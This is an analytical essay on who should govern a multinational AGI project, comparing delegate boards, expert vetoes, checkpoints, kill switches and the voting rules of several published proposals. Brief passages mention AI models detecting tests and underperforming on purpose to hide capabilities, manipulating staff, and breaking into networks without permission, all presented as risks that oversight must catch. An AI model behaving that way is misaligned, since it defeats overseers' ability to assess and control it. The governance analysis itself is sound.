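# Experts or Government Delegates: Who Should Sit on the Board of a Multinational AGI Project

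## What the board of a shared AGI project would decide and who could sit on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Some definitions are stricter than others. Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle the arrival of such systems, uses a strict one in *An international project to develop AGI*, which requires the system to do that work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. An AGI consortium is a project to develop AGI that several governments fund and oversee together. As of early December 2026, none exists. Companies build the most capable systems, and the London policy institute Chatham House notes that most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China.

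Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that thousands of European scientists and technologists have spent nearly ten years calling for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four kinds of international body, including a public-private partnership that would develop and distribute cutting-edge systems. Forethought uses Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that once ran communications satellites, as its model. Some of the advocates of a CERN for AI that Chatham House describes want a laboratory that does safety research and leaves building systems to others. Its board would have a much easier job than the board of an AGI project.

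An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. "Super Intelligence" in a White House document can therefore refer to ordinary AI.

### The decisions

Like the board of any international laboratory, the board of an AGI consortium would pass budgets, appoint a director and admit new members. It would also have to make five decisions that the board of a physics laboratory never faces.

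- Starting a large training run. Under Forethought's draft treaty, member states would need the project's approval before training any model of their own with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that training consumes).
- Using a finished model inside the project, for instance to write code or run experiments. Outsiders see nothing of this, but it may matter most, because a model that does AI research speeds up the making of its successor.
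- Releasing the model to customers or the public through an interface that the project controls and can switch off.
- Sharing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds them can run the model and alter it, and the project cannot call them back.
- Pausing: halting a run under way, or withdrawing a model already in use.

Forethought's draft has a longer list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. The list includes deployment, the release of weights, the choice of company to do the work, limits on the values and loyalties that developers train into the model, and changes to the treaty. Starting the project's own training runs, internal use and a pause would need only a simple majority, within a general scaling policy that a two-thirds majority had already agreed. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could therefore start a run alone,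 so which decisions count as major can matter as much as who sits on the board.

### One training run, step by step

A checkpoint is a stage in a model's development that the project may not pass without formal approval. Ho and colleagues mention several precautions that a checkpoint could be based on, including risk assessments before training or deployment and monitoring afterwards. Nobody has run a consortium this way, so what follows is an illustration.

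Suppose the engineers propose a training run several times larger than their last. They submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the model does not exist yet, the case has to rest on forecasts from smaller models and on the precautions around the run, which cover who can access the machines, what tests the engineers will do along the way, and which results would make them stop. The board has the least evidence at this stage, but refusing also costs little because the consortium has not yet spent the money.

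Training then takes weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the unfinished model and test them, and the board can decide in advance which test results will halt training, such as a copy breaking into a network without permission. Delegates who need instructions from their capitals cannot make the decision to halt overnight, so someone on site needs standing authority to stop the training.

When the training run ends, the engineers will want to use the model at once, and they will be tempted to skip the second approval because the model is still inside the project. That approval needs a second safety case, which can use the results of tests on the finished model. Public release needs its own safety case, and sharing the weights needs another, because a model that behaves well behind an interface may be dangerous once someone can remove its safeguards. Forethought would encrypt the weights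 and give each founding member a part of them, so that no single government could take the model for itself.

If the board splits six to six at a checkpoint, the training run stops, because the project needs the board's approval to proceed. The same split lets a run continue if the board is voting on whether to pause it. A consortium with strict checkpoints that leaves pausing to an ordinary vote therefore still risks having a divided board fail to halt a run between checkpoints.

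Forethought proposes a kill switch in each data centre that the leadership of every founding member could use. It concedes that the United States might not accept this. As a fallback, it suggests that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own chips.

### Delegates, independent members and a safety directorate

A state delegate is a board member who speaks and votes on a government's instructions, and may well be a scientist. Chatham House and Hoos and Irgens both describe how each CERN member state sends two delegates to the governing council, one to represent the government and one to represent the country's scientific interests. Each state has a single vote, so the scientific delegate can join the discussion and try to persuade the government's delegate, but she cannot vote against her own country.

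An independent member is a board member chosen for expertise who serves in a personal capacity and takes no instructions from any government, including the one that nominated them. Independent members would take part in all the board's business, including matters on which a machine-learning researcher has no special insight, such as whether to admit a new state.

A safety directorate is a unit inside the project, separate from the teams building the models, that judges only whether work is safe enough to go ahead. Its staff work full time, can rerun tests and can question engineers. Board members who meet a few times a year read a summary and have to weigh safety against cost, diplomacy and the fear of falling behind.

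The experts' influence depends on whether they can vote. Suppose a board has nine state delegates and three independent experts, and the experts think a training run is unsafe. If the experts can only advise, five delegates are enough to approve the run. If the experts can vote and approval takes a majority of all twelve members, seven delegates must support it. Supporters of expert voting less often mention that it can also make approval easier, because three experts who favour a run need only four delegates to join them, even if the other five object.

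A safety veto lets its holder block a training run or deployment on safety grounds, but not force one through. A weaker version, the suspensive veto, only delays a decision for a fixed time, say ninety days, after which the board may proceed. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during a period of runaway progress, but it assumes that the project has at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. If a rival is training a similar model elsewhere, the delay also gives that rival more time to catch up or pull ahead.

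An absolute veto has no time limit, and no rule lets another body set it aside (an override). The run stays stopped until the veto holder is satisfied. Even this veto is not strictly absolute, because the governments could amend the treaty they signed or stop funding the project.

### What exists in late 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has some of these parts, inside private companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six firms. According to Business Standard, the accord has four layers. Each company runs technical controls on its models during training and deployment, including measures to keep them from hacking into outside systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee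 of the company's board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems. The internal team roughly resembles a safety directorate, and the committee roughly resembles independent board members. The team and the committee are there to get faults fixed, which is much weaker than a veto, and no foreign government has a seat. The companies share no government-appointed auditor or testing method, so two of them could pass quite different tests.

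The United States and China discuss AI but are not building it together. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By mid-November, a planned mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not working, and senior officials were relying on direct contact (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued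 efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

The European Union's RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is even further from a consortium. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) describes how it collects pledges from companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, to provide researchers with models, computing time, data and training. Two other groupings have more members but are no closer to being a joint AGI project. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation and global governance. Canada, France and a few other governments have joined ten AI companies in a "Paris call" on safety, in which the companies promise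 early warnings and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China has signed.

The newest venture, and the closest to a shared AGI project, is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a pooling of public computing capacity and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for frontier models that should open in the second quarter of 2027. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the most detailed account, the founders put the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including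 the chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million of that over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year.

It is not an AGI consortium, at least not yet. Its founders talk about models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Its public computing time is also modest. If every processor ran at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100, a year's allowance would total about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, a little over a third of the threshold in Forethought's treaty. Newer chips would be several times faster, and industry's share would add to the total, but a single run near the threshold could still use up much of a year's supply.

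The states behind EFAI plan to form a consortium to pool their computing capacity. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit company that runs the laboratory, which will hire the researchers and pick the projects. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs, sitting in a personal capacity, will help choose the leadership, the first scientific directions and the rules for sharing public computing time. Under the announced plan, then, governments own the venture and independent experts advise it. That may be adequate for a laboratory that studies simulation, but whether it would be adequate for one that trains AGI is disputed.

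### Three positions

Some proposals would give every vote to state delegates and let scientists advise them. Others would give technical and safety experts a binding vote or a veto. A third group would mix delegates and experts on one board or leave safety judgements to a separate directorate. The disagreement is about how to choose the experts, whether they could stay independent of the governments that fund the project, when someone else should be able to override a safety veto, and whether unelected people should hold one at all.

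## The case for boards made up of government delegates

The most detailed plan for a board made up only of state delegates is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, founded by the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area with a few trusted partners, such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion. The paper does not call this an AGI project, but it aims for a laboratory that could one day push forward the world's most advanced systems.

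### A board of governments, with experts beside it

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Member Representative Board to which each country would nominate one political representative. A supermajority would have to approve each nominee, whereas most intergovernmental councils let each government choose its own delegate. The European Commission might get an extra seat to break ties. Votes would be weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority of the weighted votes. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold.

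The board would appoint the executive director and could replace them. It would set the terms of membership and have the final say on any significant decision to scale up or distribute a system. The laboratory's leaders would send the board a report every quarter, and it would otherwise not interfere in their work. This arrangement is modeled on the European Space Agency, whose council of member states oversees strategy while a director general runs operations.

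In the Brussels plan, two boards of independent experts would report to the delegates. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's main strategic choices, publish some of its findings and advise on which research programmes to start. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to scale up a programme and how widely to share a model. Neither board would have a vote on these questions or a safety veto. The delegates would appoint the first members of both boards, though members of the Mission Alignment Board would later propose their own successors for the delegates to confirm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead gives a board of technical experts binding power over new training runs.

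The Scaling and Deployment Board would also help the laboratory's leaders write a Safety and Security Framework, which would set capability thresholds and the precautions that each one triggers. If a model became good enough at synthetic biology, for example, the laboratory might have to monitor how people used it and protect the weights better against theft. The delegates would give final approval to the framework. The experts and the laboratory's director of security would then be jointly responsible for making sure that staff followed it.

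The experts would probably have the most influence where the framework sets a specific rule. Suppose it forbids releasing any model above a certain threshold until the laboratory has added a particular safeguard. The experts could point to a rule that the governments themselves had adopted, and the delegates would have to change it or find a reason to ignore it. If the framework has no rule on the matter, the experts can only recommend, and the plan does not require delegates to explain why they reject a recommendation.

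Petropoulos and colleagues expect that the structure may have to change as the technology does. A second document, the Responsible Governance Plan, would list events that trigger new checks, such as extra oversight when the stakes of a model release become very high. In principle, it could give the experts more power later. The Mission Alignment Board would draft it, but the delegates would have to approve this plan too, so the experts would gain a vote only if the governments agreed in advance to give up some of their own power.

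Petropoulos and colleagues want the delegates to serve the citizens of all the participating countries, but they propose no formal outside oversight to ensure this. When the interests of a delegate's own government differ from those of other countries' citizens, the delegate will normally follow the government's instructions.

### The back-door argument

Petropoulos and colleagues considered putting scientists, industry leaders and staff from European institutions on the board, but rejected all three. They argue that AI is becoming a geopolitical matter, and that it is better for the structure to reflect this openly than to make the institution look politically neutral and so allow hidden influence.

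They do not explain how the back door would work, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose twelve independent scientists must decide whether to release a model that would give some countries' industries a large advantage. The governments care about the result as much as if they had votes. They cannot instruct the scientists, so officials telephone them, mention next year's research budget or look for a friendlier nominee when a seat falls vacant. A scientist who gives in will describe the decision as a technical judgement, and the public will have no way to tell that it was not. On a board of delegates, a government pursues the same interest by voting in its country's name, and members of its parliament can ask the minister to defend the vote.

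That last step works only if the board publishes its votes. The plan includes whistleblower protections, public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, but no commitment to publish how each country voted.

The argument's comparison of open and hidden influence also leaves out which is stronger. A government that pressures an independent scientist may fail, but one that instructs its delegate nearly always gets the vote it wants. If half the scientists would resist hidden pressure, a board of scientists would still be much more independent than a board of delegates. Petropoulos and colleagues offer no evidence on how many would resist.

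Their own design also gives governments indirect influence over the experts, because the delegates choose the first experts, and an adviser who wants to stay on good terms with a government can soften a report. They worry about direct political interference too. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as bodies that suffered from it, and warn that countries with a lot of say over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. They would therefore keep the delegates out of daily decisions. This may work for choosing research projects, but approving a very large training run is the kind of high-stakes decision they want the delegates to make.

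### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's draft treaty starts from a different problem, how to get the United States to join at all. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it and calls the organisation "Intelsat for AGI". In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the founders are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Any country with more than 1% of the investment gets a seat on the board of governors. Companies can buy shares and collect profits but cannot vote, and the board has no independent members.

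The main idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would make the rest, which should make the project easier to agree on and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

The votes follow the shares. The United States gets 52% and the eight other founders get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, meaning those that keep out of unauthorised frontier training and do not attack members. Half of that 10% is divided equally and half by population. Other members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. If every share carried a vote, the main coalitions would look like this:

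| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decisions (more than half) | Major decisions (two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes them | Falls 14.7 points short |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes them | Passes them by 0.3 points |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Cannot pass them | Can block them |
| Everyone except the founders | 33% | Cannot pass them | Falls 0.3 points short of blocking |

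The founders can therefore run the organisation if they stay together, and the rest of the world cannot stop them even by voting together. But the eight smaller founders hold just under 2% each on average, and if one of average size refuses to go along, the United States has to find votes outside the group. A country that bought no shares would be very unlikely to have a say on the board. Even India, with almost a fifth of the world's population, would receive only about 0.9% from the shares set aside for countries in good standing, and the 1% threshold for a seat depends on investment anyway.

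The table assumes that all shares vote, but companies' shares and unsold shares carry no votes. The draft does not specify whether the two-thirds needed for major decisions is a share of all shares or only of those that can vote. If only voting shares count, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions without any ally. It would keep that power if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale.

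In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. That means six of the nine, so the United States would need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block a decision. This is the only rule that clearly stops the United States from making major decisions by itself, but the treaty text in the appendix leaves it out, so anyone who negotiated from the text alone would lose it.

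The omission matters most for the project's responsible scaling policy, which would set in advance the precautions needed for more capable models. The treaty covers this policy in one sentence and does not list it among the major decisions, so even the summary's extra condition may not apply. The United States might need only one or two large investors to reach two-thirds and write the policy, and on the less favourable way of counting it would need no one else.

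Forethought's proposal includes some safety provisions outside the voting rules. The preamble defines a safe model as one that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans such as building a novel bioweapon. The project would favour helpful capabilities over dangerous ones. Members that train their own large models would have to accept oversight to show that those models could not meaningfully automate AI research. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights.

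Most of these measures protect the members from each other. MacAskill's reason for both the split weights and the founders' shared kill switches is that the United States might seize the data centres after creating AGI. The plan gives nobody the job of judging whether a safety case is sound. The only experts with a formal role sit on a committee that would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI, and the draft does not make them responsible for deciding whether reaching it was safe.

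In a footnote for Forethought, MacAskill adds that he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. If he is right, the proposal's thin safety provisions are less of a problem, but the case for the project is also weaker.

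### What the original Intelsat did

The satellite organisation Intelsat gives some idea of how such votes work. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes, the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on the budget, contracts, launches and satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%. The European states could therefore delay one of these decisions for two months, but could not block it if those three sided with the United States.

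The members made most decisions unanimously. The Americans may have looked for consensus even when they did not need it, or the others may have seen no point in voting against them, but the record does not show which.

Allied influence over Intelsat grew in 1973, when new agreements took effect and capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill wants to copy this with interim arrangements that would be replaced within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. A satellite network still needs launches and ground stations after ten years, so a fairer share of the votes still mattered when the allies got it. But the most important decisions about AGI safety may all fall within the interim period, when the United States would have 52% of the votes.

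### The Oxford-led blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a consortium without the United States or China. The consortium would pool the computing power, talent and data of "bridge powers", the paper's term for countries that have substantial AI resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about the risks of advanced AI.

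The memo says little about who would govern the project. One short paragraph asks for quick decisions and for a combination of "member state oversight with operational autonomy for appointed leadership". A note adds that the partnership should avoid weak coordination, short-term funding and reliance on agencies not designed for frontier AI. The memo does not cover who would sit on the board, how votes would be weighted or who could stop a training run. It avoids pre-empting the founders' choices, which is reasonable because it is meant to persuade governments that the project is feasible. But if governments make these choices themselves, they will probably give the votes to their own delegates, as they did at CERN.

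### Accountability, security and money

Accountability is one argument for state delegates under any of these designs. Voters can punish a government for a bad decision, but they can't punish an independent scientist. Petropoulos and colleagues want this accountability for strategic decisions but not for daily ones. In a consortium, however, voters can punish only their own government. A Dutch voter could punish the Dutch government for supporting a reckless training run, but not the American government that supplied 52% of the votes. MacAskill also acknowledges that most people live in countries that would have almost no say under Forethought's plan, so the democratic argument for delegates is weaker than it first seems.

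A stronger argument is that only governments can carry out much of what the board decides. Under Forethought's treaty, members have to stop companies on their territory from training large models without approval, shut uncooperative countries out of trade in AI, and protect the data centres and the weights against foreign intelligence services. A board of scientists could vote for these measures but would have no police, customs officers or spies to enforce them. Governments seem unlikely to accept such duties from a body in which they have no vote.

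This argument applies much better to some decisions than to others. Sharing the weights, admitting a new member and punishing an existing one all involve the powers of the state, but judging whether a safety case is sound or stopping a training run in the consortium's own data centre does not. So the argument supports giving governments control of the first group of decisions and leaves open who should control the second.

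Even people who want to prevent superintelligence have given states the last word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with a technical body that can act quickly, but the United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The drafters expect the major powers to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, but this is untested because nobody has tried to negotiate the treaty.

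Governments may also refuse to fund a project they cannot steer, or stop funding it later. Forethought has good evidence for refusal. Within a month of the 1962 law that committed the United States to a global satellite system, the US government had decided to keep the United Nations out of the negotiations, partly because it wanted weighted votes and expected the UN to favour one vote for each country. The evidence that governments would stop funding a project is weaker. Developed countries lost interest in Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001, even though they had votes throughout. They did so because of competition, pricing rules that kept charges in poorer countries down, and the end of the Cold War.

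An AGI consortium would be more vulnerable than a physics laboratory to governments withholding money. Petropoulos and colleagues note that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, while AI chips last about four. A consortium would have to go back to its governments for billions of euros well before seven years had passed, and a government that disliked the board's decisions could refuse. Still, a government can want control of the budget without wanting control of safety judgements. A finance ministry might let an expert halt a training run if the ministry could still limit how much the run cost.

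### Delegates who all want to go faster

The main objection to a board of delegates is that its members may limit each other's power without slowing the project. A French delegate and an American one will argue about where to put the data centres and who gets the model weights. But both governments are paying because they do not want to be left behind, so neither delegate gains much from telling leaders at home that the project should wait.

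The proposals give this objection some support. Abecassis and colleagues want responsible development to be one of the partnership's goals, and they think it would attract researchers. They also tell governments that a window of opportunity is closing. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, so the longer a country waits to join, the more it has to catch up on. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a comment on a European laboratory then in planning, again lists agile governance among the things to get right. Forethought's proposal would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worthwhile because a project with a big lead could slow down later. That depends on the project actually slowing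 down, and under his voting rules the United States could decide alone whether it does.

Politicians talk the same way. On 2 December 2026, after a summit of European leaders and industrial companies in Paris, President Macron said that Europe could win the AI race and wanted to, according to Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). Governments also care about safety. Three weeks earlier, Macron had convened the Paris call, in which companies also promised to provide ways of interrupting their models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. This is a small sample, and speeches at industrial summits are a poor guide to how a delegate would vote when faced with a worrying test result.

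Experts may be in a hurry too, so the objection may not apply only to government delegates. Abecassis and colleagues hope to recruit researchers with frontier-scale computing and exciting work, and people drawn by these will not be eager to stop. Not every government will always want speed, either. A country that expects little of the profit but shares the risk of an accident has a reason to be cautious.

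How much a cautious government could do depends on the voting rule. If the Brussels laboratory set its supermajority at two-thirds, countries with just over a third of the weighted votes could block a major scaling decision. Under Forethought's rules, the eight founders other than the United States could not stop a training run by voting, even with the support of every outside investor. Their only other option would be to use the kill switches, if the United States had agreed to them. Shutting down a shared data centre over an ally's objections would be a serious diplomatic act, so a government with doubts about a safety case would probably hesitate to do it. Even the two-thirds rule helps only if some governments are worried enough to vote no, since only governments have a vote in either plan.

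## The case for a binding vote held by technical and safety experts

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project run by a single government. The United States takes direct control of AGI development, perhaps through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts. She takes no position on whether this would be wise, but she proposes measures to make it less dangerous, including a civilian board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before it could continue.

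Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts to have a vote partly because of what happened in 1945, when scientists could only advise. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that counselled the US President on nuclear energy, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. She says officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who feared an American first use of the bomb and an arms race with the Soviet Union. Many Manhattan Project scientists then disagreed with the panel's view on using the bomb against Japan, and some protested in a report and a petition.

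The example supports her less than it seems to. The four physicists did not oppose using the bomb, so giving them a vote would probably have changed nothing. The dissenters needed different physicists on the panel at least as much as they needed a binding vote.

### Four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would get its powers by law from Congress. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors who work on site, and they could order the technical teams to report to them. She borrows from the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, which can only make recommendations, but she would give her board the power to refuse approval.

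The engineers would have to present a safety case at each of four kinds of checkpoint:

- Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.
- After pre-training and before post-training, the stage in which developers refine the model and add safety features.
- Before anyone uses the model inside the project. The board could allow some uses, such as safety research, and refuse others.
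- Whenever the engineers want to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the board would have to vote to proceed. The work stops if the engineers cannot make their case, either because the model is dangerous or because nobody yet knows how to show that it is safe. The last kind of checkpoint can come up many times for the same model. For example, a board might let a model write code on a closed network in March and then have to decide in May whether to connect it to the internet.

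The board would also approve the project's plan for automating its research with AI, including a limit on how much this could speed up development. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made the work 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours checking it.

If trouble arose between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately by going to one designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. The board and a senior official would be told of any credible threat a few hours later, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and she offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause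 and a review team answers quickly. She prefers the stronger version if the project wants to take as little risk as possible, because nobody can rule out a model becoming dangerous within hours.

### Two votes or three

The proposal does not give the board's size or the fraction required for a supermajority, so these numbers are illustrative. If a five-member board needs four votes to proceed with a run, any two members can stop it. If runs instead go ahead unless a majority votes to stop them, three members must agree to stop one.

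| How the five members vote | Four votes needed to proceed | Three votes needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 1 against | Run proceeds | Run proceeds |
| 3 for, 2 against | Run stops | Run proceeds |
| 2 for, 3 against | Run stops | Run stops |
| 2 for, 1 against, 2 abstain | Run stops | Run proceeds |

If everyone votes, the two rules give different results only when the board splits three to two in favour of the run. They differ much more often when members are unsure. In the last row, only two of the five members accept that the run is safe, yet it proceeds under the second rule because the doubters are undecided.

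Members would often be unsure. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and they may do badly on purpose to hide what they can do. Hastings-Woodhouse also conceded in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. She concluded that a project that kept to her standard would probably have to pause, which would delay AGI.

The default also determines who has to persuade whom. If the run proceeds unless the board objects, a sceptical member has to show that it is dangerous, using evidence that comes mostly from people who want to continue. If the run needs approval, the engineers, who run the tests and know the model best, have to convince the sceptic. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, asks governments to take the second approach with companies, requiring them to show that their systems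 are safe before developing them. It describes this as standard practice in other high-risk sectors.

A cautious default blocks more safe runs. Suppose that each member of a five-person board has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and that their errors are independent. If the board needs four votes to proceed, it would stop about 81% of dangerous runs, but also 26% of safe ones. If it needs three votes to stop, it would catch 50% of dangerous runs and block only 6% of safe ones. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the project can tolerate delay. Engineers can return with better evidence for a safe run that the board refused, but they may be unable to undo the effects of a dangerous one.

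Real experts' mistakes would be correlated, because they would all read the same safety case and many would have similar training. If the five always agreed, both rules would stop exactly half of the dangerous runs, and the supermajority would add no protection. The supermajority therefore protects much more if the members come from different schools of thought.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let a simple majority approve a new testing method or change the reporting rules, since the board could easily reverse such decisions. Using a new model internally or restarting a paused run would require a supermajority. One worried engineer could therefore halt a run, and two of the five board members could keep it from restarting.

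### Safety and strategy

As far as possible, the board would have authority only over technical safety. It could order the project to halt, but it would not decide how to use AI for military or diplomatic advantage, or how to negotiate with a rival after a pause. These limits are partly meant to keep the board from becoming too powerful.

In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no "bright line" between safety and strategy. Board members who worry about keeping up with an adversary may accept more risk without noticing. She also gives the example of a model that makes forecasts for the government. The board can test whether the model makes things up, but it is less clear whether the board should consider that a forecast might bring about the event it predicts, or that a rival might react badly on learning what the United States can foresee.

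The overlap is larger than these examples suggest, because the board would also set the acceptable level of risk. Her model for this is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will melt down, but they have no special authority to say whether the limit should be one meltdown in 10,000 years or one in 1,000.

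Elsewhere in the proposal, Hastings-Woodhouse separates risk assessment, which describes a risk as accurately as possible, from risk management, which involves value judgements about what is worth the risk. She counts decisions to train or deploy a model as risk management, so a board that votes on training runs would be making value judgements even if all its members were engineers.

To avoid this, governments could set the risk limit in advance and have the experts judge only whether a model met it. That works for reactors because engineers largely agree about how to estimate the risk, but AI experts do not. If governments set the limit at a 1% chance of catastrophe, and one expert estimates 0.1% while another estimates 20%, the result depends on which expert is on the board.

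Even a research laboratory needs more than technical judgement, according to Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit, LawZero, works on safer methods of building AI. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting its board to face decisions that are "not just technical", including whom to work with, how to share the results and how to prevent others from using them as a tool of domination.

### When several states pay

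A consortium has no Congress, so the board's powers would have to come from a treaty, which could make them more secure. A later Congress could abolish a national board with an ordinary law, but one member of a consortium could not normally rewrite the treaty alone. Voting rules that favour one country as heavily as Forethought's draft does would weaken this protection.

A multinational board would find it harder to enforce its votes than a national one. If engineers ignore a national board's order to stop a run, the board can appeal to the courts or to Congress. The consortium's data centre would be in a member's territory, perhaps in Texas. If the board voted to stop a run there and the US government wanted it to continue, the engineers would have to choose between an international body and a government that could send police to the site. A treaty veto would have little effect unless the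 board, or someone loyal to it, could physically switch off the machines.

Hastings-Woodhouse also lets the President halt training immediately, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. A consortium would have to decide whether every head of government should have this power. If all of them did, any member could stop a run for reasons unrelated to safety. If only the American president did, the other members would have less control than the country hosting the computers.

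The line between safety and strategy would also matter more in a consortium, because the strategic losses from a refusal would fall unevenly among members instead of on one government, as in a national project. The United States might lose little from a six-month pause if its own companies were still strong, while the Netherlands could lose its only access to a frontier model. A refusal to let the model work on cyber defence would hurt a member under attack much more than one at peace. The governments that lost most would look at the nationalities of the experts who voted no, however sound their reasons.

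The list of four checkpoints leaves out some of the consortium's decisions, including public release and sharing the weights with member states. After a halt, the American plan relies on the wider policy establishment to deal with other countries. A consortium would have as many policy establishments as it had members, so it would still need a body of state delegates alongside the experts. Including China would add another problem, because independent regulators fit poorly with China's political system.

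### What other proposals give to experts

The best-known early plan for a multinational project is cautious by default but does not name who would judge whether a model is safe. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban all training runs elsewhere above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the threshold in Forethought's treaty. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build more capable models if it succeeded, but would stop building and wait for new evidence if it could not prove that a model was safe.

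Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would decide whether the proof was good enough. They give four criteria for choosing researchers (expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation) but none for choosing a board. The omission matters more because of the secrecy they recommend. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so few could see a whole safety case, and they could go to prison for revealing classified information, so outsiders would see none of it.

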